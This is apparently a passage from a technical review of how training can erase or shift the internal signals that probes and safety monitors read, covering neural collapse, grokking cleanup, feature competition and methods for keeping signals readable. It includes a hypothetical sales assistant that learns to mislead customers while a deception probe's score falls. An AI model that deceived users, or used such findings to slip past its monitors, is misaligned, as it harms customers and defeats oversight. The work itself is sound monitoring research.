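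They then trained new probes on the same network to recognise ten different classes of image from another dataset. These probes usually worked best at the last layer before the tunnel and got worse inside it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. In fully connected networks, extra layers only lengthened the tunnel, which always began at about the fourth layer.

Later work found that the effect depends on the training data. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) points out that the original experiments used only 32 × 32 pixel images and older kinds of network. In otherwise identical 17-layer networks, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with 32 × 32 images but only layers 13 to 16 with 224 × 224 images. Richer inputs appear to lead more of the network's layers to process useful detail.

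The choice of loss also matters. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, using nine different losses. They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall, so complete collapse gives a value of 1. They fitted new linear classifiers to the last hidden layer for other tasks, such as telling car models apart. The table shows five of the nine losses.

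| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | New classifier, cars | New classifier, pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Across all nine losses, greater class separation went with lower accuracy on new tasks (rank correlation −0.93). Accuracy fell least on Pets, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds in that test are also ImageNet classes. A new classifier could still recover the distinctions needed to predict the original labels, but many others were lost.

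The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also ran a comparison that varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the training task, stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 77.6%, so it did not reveal the decline on cars.

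The damage was confined to roughly the last third of the network, and representations before that point were similar under all nine losses. Fine-tuning the whole network on each new task nearly eliminated the differences. A monitor placed in the middle would therefore have lost much less than one at the last layer.

### Why next-token prediction preserves more

A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits. A language model predicts a token at every position in a text, and to predict well it has to distinguish any two contexts that make different continuations likely.

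At the last layer, collapse could merge two contexts only if the model should predict the same probabilities for the next token after both. Earlier layers can discard even less, because later positions read their activations through attention. A detail that doesn't affect the next word may affect one a hundred words later. For example, whether a character in a story is lying changes much of what follows, so a model that discarded this detail would predict the rest less well.

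*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) suggests a related reason. An image and its label are different kinds of data, but a language model's input and output are both text, and each output becomes part of the input for the next prediction. This makes it hard to compress one without compressing the other.

Full collapse is also geometrically impossible when the vocabulary is large. Keeping C class means all the same distance from one another requires at least C − 1 dimensions, so a model with 4,096-dimensional activations can't do it for 50,000 tokens.

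One objection is that long contexts almost never repeat, so each one appears in the training data with exactly one next token, just as each image has one label. The theory of neural collapse then predicts that a sufficiently powerful network will organise its last layer by next token alone. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this prediction in *Structure Before Collapse*, using small transformers that predict a single token from a made-up language.

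In the simplest language tested, each input names a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes. The output is one of eight tokens, such as "red circle". Early in training, the last layer reflected shared attributes, so red circles were closer to red squares than to blue stars. After thousands of passes through the same 800 examples, this structure weakened and the eight outputs became closer to equally spaced. Larger models showed both the early structure and the later collapse more strongly. Two more complex languages gave similar results, although the collapse was less complete.

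This would affect different probes in different ways. The shade varies within an output, so complete collapse would make it unreadable. The colour follows from the output, and a linear probe trained on all eight outputs could still read it, because a flat boundary can split eight such points into any two groups. But the probe would no longer generalise to outputs missing from its training data. Suppose a researcher trains it only on circles, so that its direction is

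w = μ(red circle) − μ(blue circle)

After collapse, the mean of every other output has the same inner product with both of these means, so it scores w·μ = 0. Red and blue squares get the same score, so the probe's AUC on them is 0.5. Before collapse, the same probe could have recognised red in any shape. A deception probe trained on a few kinds of lie relies on this sort of generalisation.

Large language models probably don't get this far. Zhao and colleagues note that developers usually train them on mostly fresh text, without thousands of repetitions. In their experiments, the attributes could also remain visible in earlier layers after the last layer had begun to collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examined hundreds of language models and found that measures of neural collapse grow with model size and amount of training. But it also describes these models as undertrained by the theory's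 standards, with next tokens that are numerous and very unequal in frequency. Nobody has shown that neural collapse removes a property worth monitoring from a large language model.

### Measurements through pretraining and post-training

Conklin and colleagues tracked compression in the language model OLMo2 7B by using public checkpoints to estimate how much its activations reveal about the input tokens. The estimate rose early in pretraining and then fell slowly for most of the run. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but in the 1-billion version the estimate never fell much after its initial rise. In two other families of models, post-training barely changed the estimate.

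The method scales every activation to the same length, compares its direction with a set of random directions, and measures how evenly the results spread out. A smoothing parameter replaces the bin width. The resulting estimates are not true bits, for the reasons raised in the earlier dispute, so Conklin and colleagues use them to compare models on the same data, not as absolute values.

A fall in this measure also does not necessarily weaken a deception probe. At the simplest level of the analysis, a fall means that the activations identify the current token less precisely. In larger models, a smaller share of the measured information was about single tokens and more was about context, which deception usually depends on.

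In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank. In the OLMo and Pythia models, it fell sharply at the very start of pretraining, grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. In the post-training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers both raised effective rank, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it.

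Effective rank can fall without the model losing information, because the directions with the most variance can grow while the smaller ones stay exactly as they were. In one of their own tests, removing the ten directions with the most variance from the activations of OLMo-2 7B lowered its accuracy on a set of science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. The model's answers depended on many directions that each contribute little to the total variance.

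Together, the two studies show that pretraining and reinforcement learning can compress activations overall. Neither fitted probes for a safety-relevant property at successive checkpoints, so they do not show which properties, if any, become harder to read.

### Erasure and drift in one study

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) fitted fresh probes and observed both erasure and drift. It studied natural-language autoencoders, in which one network, the verbaliser, explains an activation in a short text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Users often treat a good reconstruction as a sign that the text is accurate.

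Dingeto tested a publicly released verbaliser for Qwen-2.5-7B and found that replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably harmed the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims, although the test may have missed some. In smaller experiments, verbalisers and reconstructors that were trained together developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on words that were false.

For those experiments, Dingeto trained small transformers from scratch on 120,000 stories built from templates. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Probes read the activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so we know exactly which facts the activation could contain.

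Training a model so that its activations are easier to reconstruct might make explanations more accurate. Dingeto added a term to the training objective that pulled each activation towards its own reconstruction. At every strength tested, this removed facts that probes could previously read. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, so the facts had been erased. Yet the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, did not change.

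A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose the reconstruction keeps only part of the activation, Ph, where P is a projection. If we apply the pull directly to the activation, with learning rate η and strength λ, each step gives

h ← h − ηλ(h − Ph)

Each step leaves the part that the reconstruction captures unchanged and multiplies the part it misses by 1 − ηλ, just as weight decay shrinks an unused weight. The model's predictions may have stayed accurate because it could look back at the earlier words whenever it needed a fact, without storing the fact where the probe read.

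Because ordinary language modelling has no such term, this experiment doesn't show that pretraining or fine-tuning erases these facts. It does show that erasure can leave perplexity unchanged, so a developer who watched only the model's predictions would miss it. The added term was meant to make the activations easier to interpret. It wasn't detector pressure, because it didn't reward low probe scores.

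Dingeto found a different result when models simply continued training. Frozen probes fell close to chance within 1,500 steps in all three models. Probes transferred between models trained from different random seeds were at chance in all six pairs. But in all nine cases, an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) restored the probe's original performance. Dingeto fitted the map to about 7,000 pairs of activations, without labels, much as Duan did for larger models. The models therefore still encoded the facts, and the probes failed because the representations had drifted.

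A map limited to pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the movement was not only a rotation. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or shearing along 16 to 64 of the 256 dimensions. These frozen probes did far worse than most of Duan's, possibly because small models trained on synthetic stories change more than large pretrained ones do under fine-tuning.

### Training a model to keep content readable

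Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers, or heads, to the model during training. Each head reads an activation and predicts a known fact about the text. The model trains on the sum of two losses:

L = L_language + w L_heads

The gradient of the second term passes into the model, so the model learns activations from which the heads can read the chosen facts. Training therefore rewards the model for being readable, which is the reverse of detector pressure. A head and the model could still adapt to each other in some peculiar way, so Dingeto measured success only with separate probes fitted afterwards.

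In the story models, these fresh probes read all the chosen facts perfectly, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the usual unit for this loss). The private codes also disappeared. Dingeto then continued the pretraining of Pythia-160M, a small public language model, with heads that detected which of a set of common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. For 64 words, fresh probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1% in perplexity, which is within the margin of error. For 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15% to 22% in perplexity.

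The heads can also fail unnoticed. In a first attempt with 512 words, they reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, which is usually correct for rare words. Fresh probes showed that the words had become no easier to read. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed this.

Readable content made it possible to check explanations. In one test, an attacker replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, picked so that the reconstruction score barely worsened. A probe on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.508 on the ordinary model. The RECAP model had no advantage for words outside the chosen set.

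The most important result for monitoring came when Dingeto removed the heads and fine-tuned Pythia on plain language modelling. This version had learned to keep both the 64 words and which of them stood eight tokens earlier readable. The table shows results for fresh probes fitted at each step, with AUCs for two groups of chosen words. The control model never had heads.

| Fine-tuning steps | AUC, heads removed | AUC, control | Earlier word, heads removed | Earlier word, control |
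|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 | 99.1% | 11.5% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 | 16.9% | 13.6% |

Training on an ordinary objective, with no penalty on being monitored, did erase readability, but only the extra readability that the heads had created. Probes on the control model worked as well at the end as at the start, and so did probes for words that the heads had never covered. New text from the original training distribution produced the same decline, so a change of subject matter didn't cause it.

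The decline was probably too fast to come from random weight changes. At Dingeto's learning rate of 0.0001, 250 random steps would move a weight by only about 0.0016, while a steady gradient could move it by 0.025. More likely, language modelling changed how the model used the activations as soon as the head loss no longer constrained them. If so, a developer can't make a signal permanent by training it in once. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much more of the signal, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 and 89.1% accuracy on the earlier word after 2,000 steps. Dingeto ran each of these fine-tuning tests only once.

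It is uncertain whether such heads could protect a deception signal. All the facts in these experiments came straight from the text, so Dingeto had exact labels for them. Deception has no such labels, and a head trained on imperfect ones would preserve whatever they measured. A readable fact also may not influence the model. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a head might maintain a copy of a signal for the monitor while the model relied on something else.

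## What the cleanup phase of grokking removes

In most of the experiments so far, training erased information that was not needed to meet the objective. Training can also remove a mechanism that still gives correct answers, once a more efficient one can give them too. The best-studied case is grokking, a delayed jump in generalisation. A network fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new ones for thousands of steps, then learns to get them right fairly quickly. During the jump, it discards much of what it had memorised. A monitored signal might disappear in the same way if it were part of the discarded mechanism.

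### Three phases of learning to add

The standard example of grokking is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each epoch was one update on the whole training set. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000.

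Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It combines these to get the angle for a + b, and gives each possible answer c a score close to a multiple of

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few values of k, the "key frequencies". If c is correct, every cosine equals 1. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998. This network used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which rarely favour the same wrong answer.

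Memorised answers have no such regular pattern, so they spread over many frequencies. This let Nanda and colleagues separate the two mechanisms within one network. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only a constant and the key-frequency part of its output, so it is low if the general circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only the key-frequency part, so it is low if the memorised answers are enough.

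| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, restricted loss falls, which shows that the general circuit is improving. Excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly depends on that circuit, even for pairs it had memorised. The general circuit is therefore in place well before test accuracy jumps, but an ordinary training log would not reveal this because training loss and test loss barely move during this phase.

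Test accuracy stays low at this stage because the remaining memorised part still produces wrong scores on new pairs. If the general circuit gives the right answer a score of 6 and the memorised part gives some wrong answer a score of 8, the network answers incorrectly. Once the memorised part has shrunk enough to give that answer only 5, the network answers correctly. Accuracy can therefore jump even if both mechanisms change gradually.

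Cleanup left little of the memorised solution behind. In the finished network, removing the directions that carry the key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The cleanup phase lasted 4,600 epochs, which at these settings is long enough for weight decay to shrink a weight that the loss no longer maintains to about 1% of its size.

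### Why the cheaper circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay removes one circuit and keeps the other. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by raising its scores, which makes it more confident. Larger scores normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The network can reduce this penalty without losing confidence by getting more of its output from the efficient circuit.

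Their simplified model has a general circuit and a memorising circuit that give identical scores on the training data. The training loss then depends only on their combined output, w_G + w_M. Let P_G and P_M be the weight norm each circuit needs for one unit of output. The penalty from weight decay is proportional to

(w_G^(1/κ) P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) P_M)²

Multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. The simulation by Varma and colleagues uses P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. The table gives the penalty for several ways of producing a combined output of 9, first with κ = 1.2 and then with κ = 2.

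| Output of general circuit | Output of memorising circuit | Penalty, κ = 1.2 | Penalty, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 36 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 9 |

All four rows have the same training loss, so only the penalty distinguishes them. With κ = 1.2, the best split is 8 to 1, and the memorising circuit shrinks but survives. With κ = 2 or more, only the general circuit remains. A probe's signal could therefore weaken in the first case and disappear in the second.

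In the simulation, the delay occurred only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When both circuits developed at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. The general circuit never took over when it was less efficient.

### When memorising is cheaper

A general circuit for addition needs no changes when the training set grows, but a memorising circuit has to store more answers. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that almost all of their output came from the general circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights for the same confidence, and the general ones did not. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and the memorising circuit should be more efficient below it.

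They therefore predicted that grokking could run backwards. They trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell, in many cases nearly to zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. As their theory predicts, the dataset size at which it happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

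Ungrokking differs from the slow loss in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, where the remaining data no longer maintained the link between deleted rules and their symbols. In ungrokking, the general circuit still gives the right answer to every remaining example, but memorisation replaces it because weight decay penalises a few memorised answers less.

The critical size depends on a network's starting point. Networks that had already generalised kept about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas one trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits a network finds. The two mechanisms can also coexist near the threshold. At least six of 200 runs ended with clear but partial generalisation.

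A network can lose the general solution even when its data stays the same. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), test accuracy fell substantially when networks kept training long after grokking, while training accuracy stayed almost perfect. This also happened in a GPT2 model, though on a task designed to induce grokking. Weight decay, which removes memorised answers, reduced the decline, so it may also help protect the general circuit after grokking.

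### Does grokking need weight decay?

Several results support the weight-decay account. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, after memorisation, training with weight decay approximately minimises the size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides generalisation into two stages and finds that weight decay dominates the second. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay clearly speeds up grokking with two common optimisers, but not with a third.

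*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) changed the learning rule instead. Some rules, such as feedback alignment, don't follow the true gradient of the loss. They can keep changing the weights in directions that don't affect the training outputs, which prevents weight decay from removing the weight in those directions. Networks trained with feedback alignment fitted the training set but still had near-zero test accuracy after 15,000 epochs. Across nine configurations, the amount of weight left in these directions separated the networks that grokked from those that did not.

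But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but they did see it when they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking in modular arithmetic without weight decay, and with weights that grew throughout training. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete for such cases. They suspect that gradient descent also favours the general circuit, and that weight decay strengthens this bias.

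Other theories emphasise competing circuits less. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several, including a transition from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy stage, a network fits its data while its internal features stay close to their random starting values. It learns useful features only later. Another theory attributes grokking to "slingshots", sudden instabilities caused by the optimiser, but many of Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without them. If pressures other than weight decay can replace one mechanism with another, turning weight decay off would not fully protect a monitored signal.

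### A probe that weakened after grokking

In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 150,000 weights to report how many brackets were still open at each position in a string, a number called the depth. The training used only 50 strings and a weight decay of 1. At grokking, a linear probe on the first layer predicted depth with an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation. Later in training, the linear probe's R² fell to an average of 0.86, while a small nonlinear probe still reached 0.99.

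To test whether weight decay was responsible, Xu continued training from a checkpoint after grokking with four different strengths:

| Weight decay | R² of linear probe | Test accuracy | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 97.3% | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 97.2% | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.85 | 98.2% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 98.5% | 14.3 |

The nonlinear probe stayed at 0.99 throughout, so the network had re-encoded depth in a form that linear probes recover less well. This incidental loss affected the quantity that the network had to output. The task preserved the information without keeping it linearly readable at that layer, whereas earlier results suggested that a signal survives as long as the task uses it.

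Intermediate quantities differed even more. A linear probe could tell whether a token was an opening or closing bracket with an R² of 0.99 in a network that had only memorised its training strings, but 0.30 in one that had grokked. The two networks were trained separately, one with weight decay and one without, so the comparison doesn't show whether the signal declined during training in either.

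Some of Xu's numbers are hard to reconcile. One plot shows the linear probe falling to 0.67, but the average over three seeds was 0.86 with a spread of only 0.01. A quadratic probe reached 0.59, although quadratic probes normally include linear ones as a special case and should do at least as well unless they overfit. The consistent effect of changing weight decay is better evidence than any single value.

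### From memorised sums to safety signals

Cleanup removes a redundant way of producing an output and leaves the output intact. This could matter for safety if a probe relies on the part that is removed. Suppose that reinforcement learning rewards a sales assistant for closing sales, and the model learns to mislead customers. At first it works out what a customer believes and which facts would put them off, then chooses a false answer. A deception probe detects this reasoning. With more training, the model might skip the reasoning and produce a stock answer, such as the same inflated figure whenever someone asks about battery life. Customers would still get false answers, but the probe's score would fall, even though nothing in training rewarded a lower score.

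A fresh probe might not solve this. If a researcher trained it on labelled answers from the new model, it could learn to recognise questions about batteries. It would then perform well on similar conversations but fail to detect any other kind of lie.

This can happen only if the two routes give almost the same outputs on the training inputs and the signal belongs only to the discarded route. If other tasks still use the signal, the probe should fail only in the sales conversations, a partial loss like the one in the grammar experiment.

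The habit must also be more efficient than the deliberation, which is harder to establish. In modular addition, the general calculation replaced the stored answers, and a habit resembles a stored answer more than a calculation. If the comparison holds, separate habits become less efficient as the range of situations grows, while one general procedure stays about as efficient. Deliberation should then survive training on varied situations and be most vulnerable when training repeats a narrow set of them, as in ungrokking. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one repetitive job would have more reason to worry about losing the deliberation than one who trains it on many jobs.

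The size of the weights may also be the wrong measure of a circuit's efficiency. Varma and colleagues point out that large networks face other constraints, such as limited room in their activations and interference between circuits. Their explanation of grokking also assumes an inefficient circuit that the network learns quickly and an efficient one that it learns slowly, with nothing in between. In realistic settings, they expect many circuits that contribute different abilities and vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. A series of partial shortcuts might then gradually replace a deliberative route, without any sudden change that an operator could notice.

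A probe that stops firing may still be correct. A probe that detects whether the adding network has memorised its input pair should stop firing after cleanup, because the memory is gone. In the sales example, a silent probe would correctly indicate that the deliberation had stopped, but it would mislead an operator who took it to mean that the false answers had stopped too. So whether a silent probe has failed depends on whether the operator wants to detect a mechanism or a behaviour.

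Researchers have demonstrated cleanup only for memorisation circuits in small networks, so the claim that it could also remove safety signals is an argument by analogy. Support for that analogy would have to come from larger models, where the evidence for grokking is uncertain.

### Evidence from language models

Grokking normally requires a limited training set that the network sees many times. Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on new five-digit sums at every step showed no gap between training and test loss, while one restricted to 700 sums grokked. Language-model pretraining is closer to the first case because it mostly uses fresh text. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets and is not a practical concern in training frontier models.

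Two studies nevertheless report something similar in pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, or experts, and sends each token to a few of them. They found that for some groups of training texts, the loss settled at a low value well before the model improved on related benchmark questions. The delay varied between groups, so the model did not improve all at once.

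After the loss on a group of texts had settled, those texts also began to pass through more similar sequences of experts. This resembles a move from processing each text separately to processing them in a shared way. The trend was strongest in the early layers, but in the last layer the routes became more varied. Benchmark accuracy rose as the routes converged, and its correlations with the distance between routes were stronger than −0.9. But any two quantities that change steadily over ten checkpoints will correlate strongly. Similar routing also doesn't show that the model removed an older mechanism, since the same experts could be performing different computations.

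Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise this study in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* for fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, since the delay may then not come from pretraining alone. They trained smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, for 2,000 steps and tested their grammar directly. The models learned to prefer correct sentences earlier when the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. They usually reached the same accuracy on other sentences 100 to 900 steps later.

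Muckatira and colleagues also measured how well a direction in the last layer, recomputed at each checkpoint, separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Separation generally improved as the models generalised, and the differences between the two kinds of sentence spread over more dimensions. Xu found the opposite in the bracket network, but measured the decline after grokking, while these runs covered only very early pretraining. Muckatira and colleagues selected grammatical rules that showed a delay, so we can't tell from their results how common such delays are.

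Ordinary fine-tuning is probably too short for weight decay to remove a circuit in this way. In Nanda and colleagues' run, weight decay would shrink a weight that the loss did not maintain to about 37% of its size in 1,000 epochs, and cleanup ended after 14 such periods. In fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, one period takes a million steps. With the same weight decay and a learning rate of 0.0003, which is more typical of pretraining, 14 periods take about 470,000 steps, so cleanup by weight decay is more plausible in a long pretraining run.

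Researchers have also used the word "grokking" for sudden progress in reinforcement learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles that it could not solve in 128 attempts. After a warm-up that rewarded partly correct programs, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. The model was failing its training task before the jump, so it had no successful memorised solution to replace. Weight decay can't explain the jump either, because at their learning rate of 0.0000005, even a weight decay of 1 would need two million steps to shrink an unused weight to 37% of its original size.

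*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such plateaus, may be more relevant to probes. It studies models that train on easy and hard tasks together. Updates from the easy tasks keep sharpening internal features long after the reward on those tasks has levelled off, and this eventually helps with the harder ones. A frozen probe's readings could therefore drift while reward is flat and the model seems to have stopped changing.

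## How features compete and displace one another

In grokking, one complete mechanism replaces another. Individual features, the separate properties a network represents in its activations, can also displace each other. They compete for gradient, which shrinks once any feature makes the network confident of the right answer, and for a layer's limited dimensions.

A feature can lose this competition before or after it becomes readable. If a network never learns a feature because another one already solves the task, no probe for it ever worked, so nothing has disappeared. A feature disappears only if the network first learns it and then loses it. The finished networks may look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires earlier checkpoints.

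### Competition for gradient

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The cause lies in the standard classification loss. Suppose a label y is +1 or −1, and a simple model adds up weighted features to get an output, Σ wⱼxⱼ. The margin m is y times this output, so it is large when the model is confidently right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and gradient descent changes each weight at the rate

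dwⱼ/dt = σ(−m) y xⱼ

where σ is the logistic function and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The factor σ(−m) is the same for every feature. It equals 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once one feature alone produces a margin of 5, a second predictive feature grows about 75 times more slowly than it did at the start.

For example, suppose every input contains a strong feature, with yx = 3, and a weak one, with yx = 1. If both weights start at zero, the weak feature contributes only 0.5 to the margin by the time the total margin reaches 5. Without the strong feature, it would have contributed 2.6 after the same amount of training. But its contribution never shrinks, because σ(−m) is always positive and each update strengthens it slightly. Gradient starvation alone can therefore explain why a feature fails to develop, but not why an existing one disappears.

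With weight decay of strength λ, however, the weak feature's weight w changes at the rate σ(−m) − λw, so it shrinks whenever λw is greater than σ(−m). If λ is 0.01 and the weak feature is alone, its weight settles at 3.36. Suppose the network then develops the strong feature too, perhaps because that one takes longer to learn. The margin m rises, which shrinks the gradient that maintained the weak feature. The weak feature's weight falls by 84%, to 0.52, although the feature still predicts every label correctly.

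In a deeper network, the weak feature can vanish completely. Suppose one weight computes the feature in a hidden layer and another passes it on to the output, so that its contribution to the margin is the product of the two. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other weight. If the two are equal, both change at the rate

dw/dt = (σ(−m) − λ)w

With λ = 0.01, the weak feature's weights decay towards zero whenever the margin is above 4.6. A feature three times as strong keeps growing until the margin reaches 5.7, which is too high for the weak feature to persist. The weak feature's hidden activation fades along with its weights, so eventually even a newly trained probe would fail to detect it.

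This assumes that the strong feature works on every example. Examples where it is missing or misleading keep a low margin and still supply gradient for the weak feature. A language model's loss behaves similarly, with one minus the probability of the correct token in place of σ(−m). The gradient for a feature that represents deception would become negligible only where simpler cues already make the next token almost certain, and much ordinary text is less predictable than that.

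*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proves a related result for very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their weights. When two features interact and training uses logistic loss with weight decay, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The theorem compares networks only at the end of training, so it does not show whether the response to the weaker feature rose and then fell.

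In one experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, networks had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digits' colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and a network trained on greyscale images scored 73.0%. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which in theory stops one feature from blocking the learning of another, raised the score to 68.4%. The network trained with this penalty had learned both colour and shape. The ordinary network relied on colour, but the experiment tested its outputs rather than its activations, so a probe might still have been able to read the digit's shape.

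### Visual attributes that training suppresses

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did measure decodability before and after training. One of their datasets showed a shape in various colours and textures. Another showed a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of a different letter (the texture). They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to label one attribute while the others varied independently of the label. They then fitted linear probes for every attribute to the upper layers.

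An untrained network's random weights scramble an image but keep much of its information in a form that probes can use. In an untrained AlexNet, probes on the last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly. On the letter images, they identified both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy on the letters was about 25%.

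Training made the labelled attribute easier to read, unless probe accuracy was already at its ceiling. Probes for the other attributes did worse than in the untrained network but still better than chance, which was 14.3% for the shape images. Training therefore removed some of the readable information about attributes the task did not require. That information came from the random starting weights, so the result is weaker evidence about features built by training, which are the ones most monitors read.

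Training could make an attribute harder to read even when that attribute predicted the label perfectly. When every shape had its own colour, either attribute was enough to solve the task. Colour remained almost perfectly readable, but shape became harder to read than before training at two of the three AlexNet layers tested. When shape and texture were paired in the same way, the network favoured shape. In each case, it favoured the attribute that had been easier to read before training.

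In a simpler experiment, the network never learned one feature and partly lost another that it had learned. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits containing two features, an easy one that a single linear layer could compute and a hard one that required at least one hidden layer. The hard feature depended on whether two particular digits differed, and it matched the label 90% of the time.

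When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks relied more on it than on the hard feature, which predicted the label better. Linear probes then decoded the hard feature poorly, and nonlinear probes trained on more data did only slightly better. The networks had apparently never computed the hard feature, although the individual digits it combines remained fairly easy to decode.

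When the easy feature matched the label only 65% of the time, however, the networks came to rely on it and then relied on it less. Before training, a probe could already read the feature with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Early in training, the probe's accuracy and the networks' reliance on the feature both rose sharply. Both then fell as the networks learned the hard feature, though not to chance. The average of five runs clearly shows displacement, but the experiment does not isolate its cause.

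### Competition for space

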